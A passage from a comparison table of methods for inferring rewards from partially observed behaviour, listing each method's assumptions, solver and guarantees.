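| Belief tracking (Straub and colleagues) | Private, noisy observations | The form of the dynamics, noise and costs | Senses and muscles | No | Local linear approximation | None proved |
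| Margins, known controller (Choi and Kim) | Observations | The POMDP and the controller | Nowhere | Yes | A linear programme | No checked one-step change helps |
| Margins, recorded beliefs (Choi and Kim) | Observations, with perfect recall | The POMDP and the observations | Nowhere | Each weight update is | A POMDP planner, every round | Similar reward if feature totals match |
| Bayesian reward inference | Observations, with perfect recall | The POMDP (or an estimate of it) and a prior | Choice of action | Not in general | A POMDP planner, for many rewards | Correct probabilities if the model and prior are right |
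| Decision boundaries (Hüyük and colleagues) | Observations, perhaps misinterpreted | The set of hidden states and the observations | Choice of action | No | No planner | A local optimum at best |
| Revealed preference (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy) | Private observations | True states and final actions in two or more settings | The observations | Yes | A convex feasibility solver | Finds every reward that passes, given exact frequencies |
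| Filling gaps (Bogert and colleagues) | The state | The dynamics and a partial record | Choice of action | No | Soft values over states, every round | A local optimum at best |
| Measuring gaps (Benac and colleagues) | More than the record contains | The record, and that the demonstrator is competent | Choice of action | No | A neural network | None proved |
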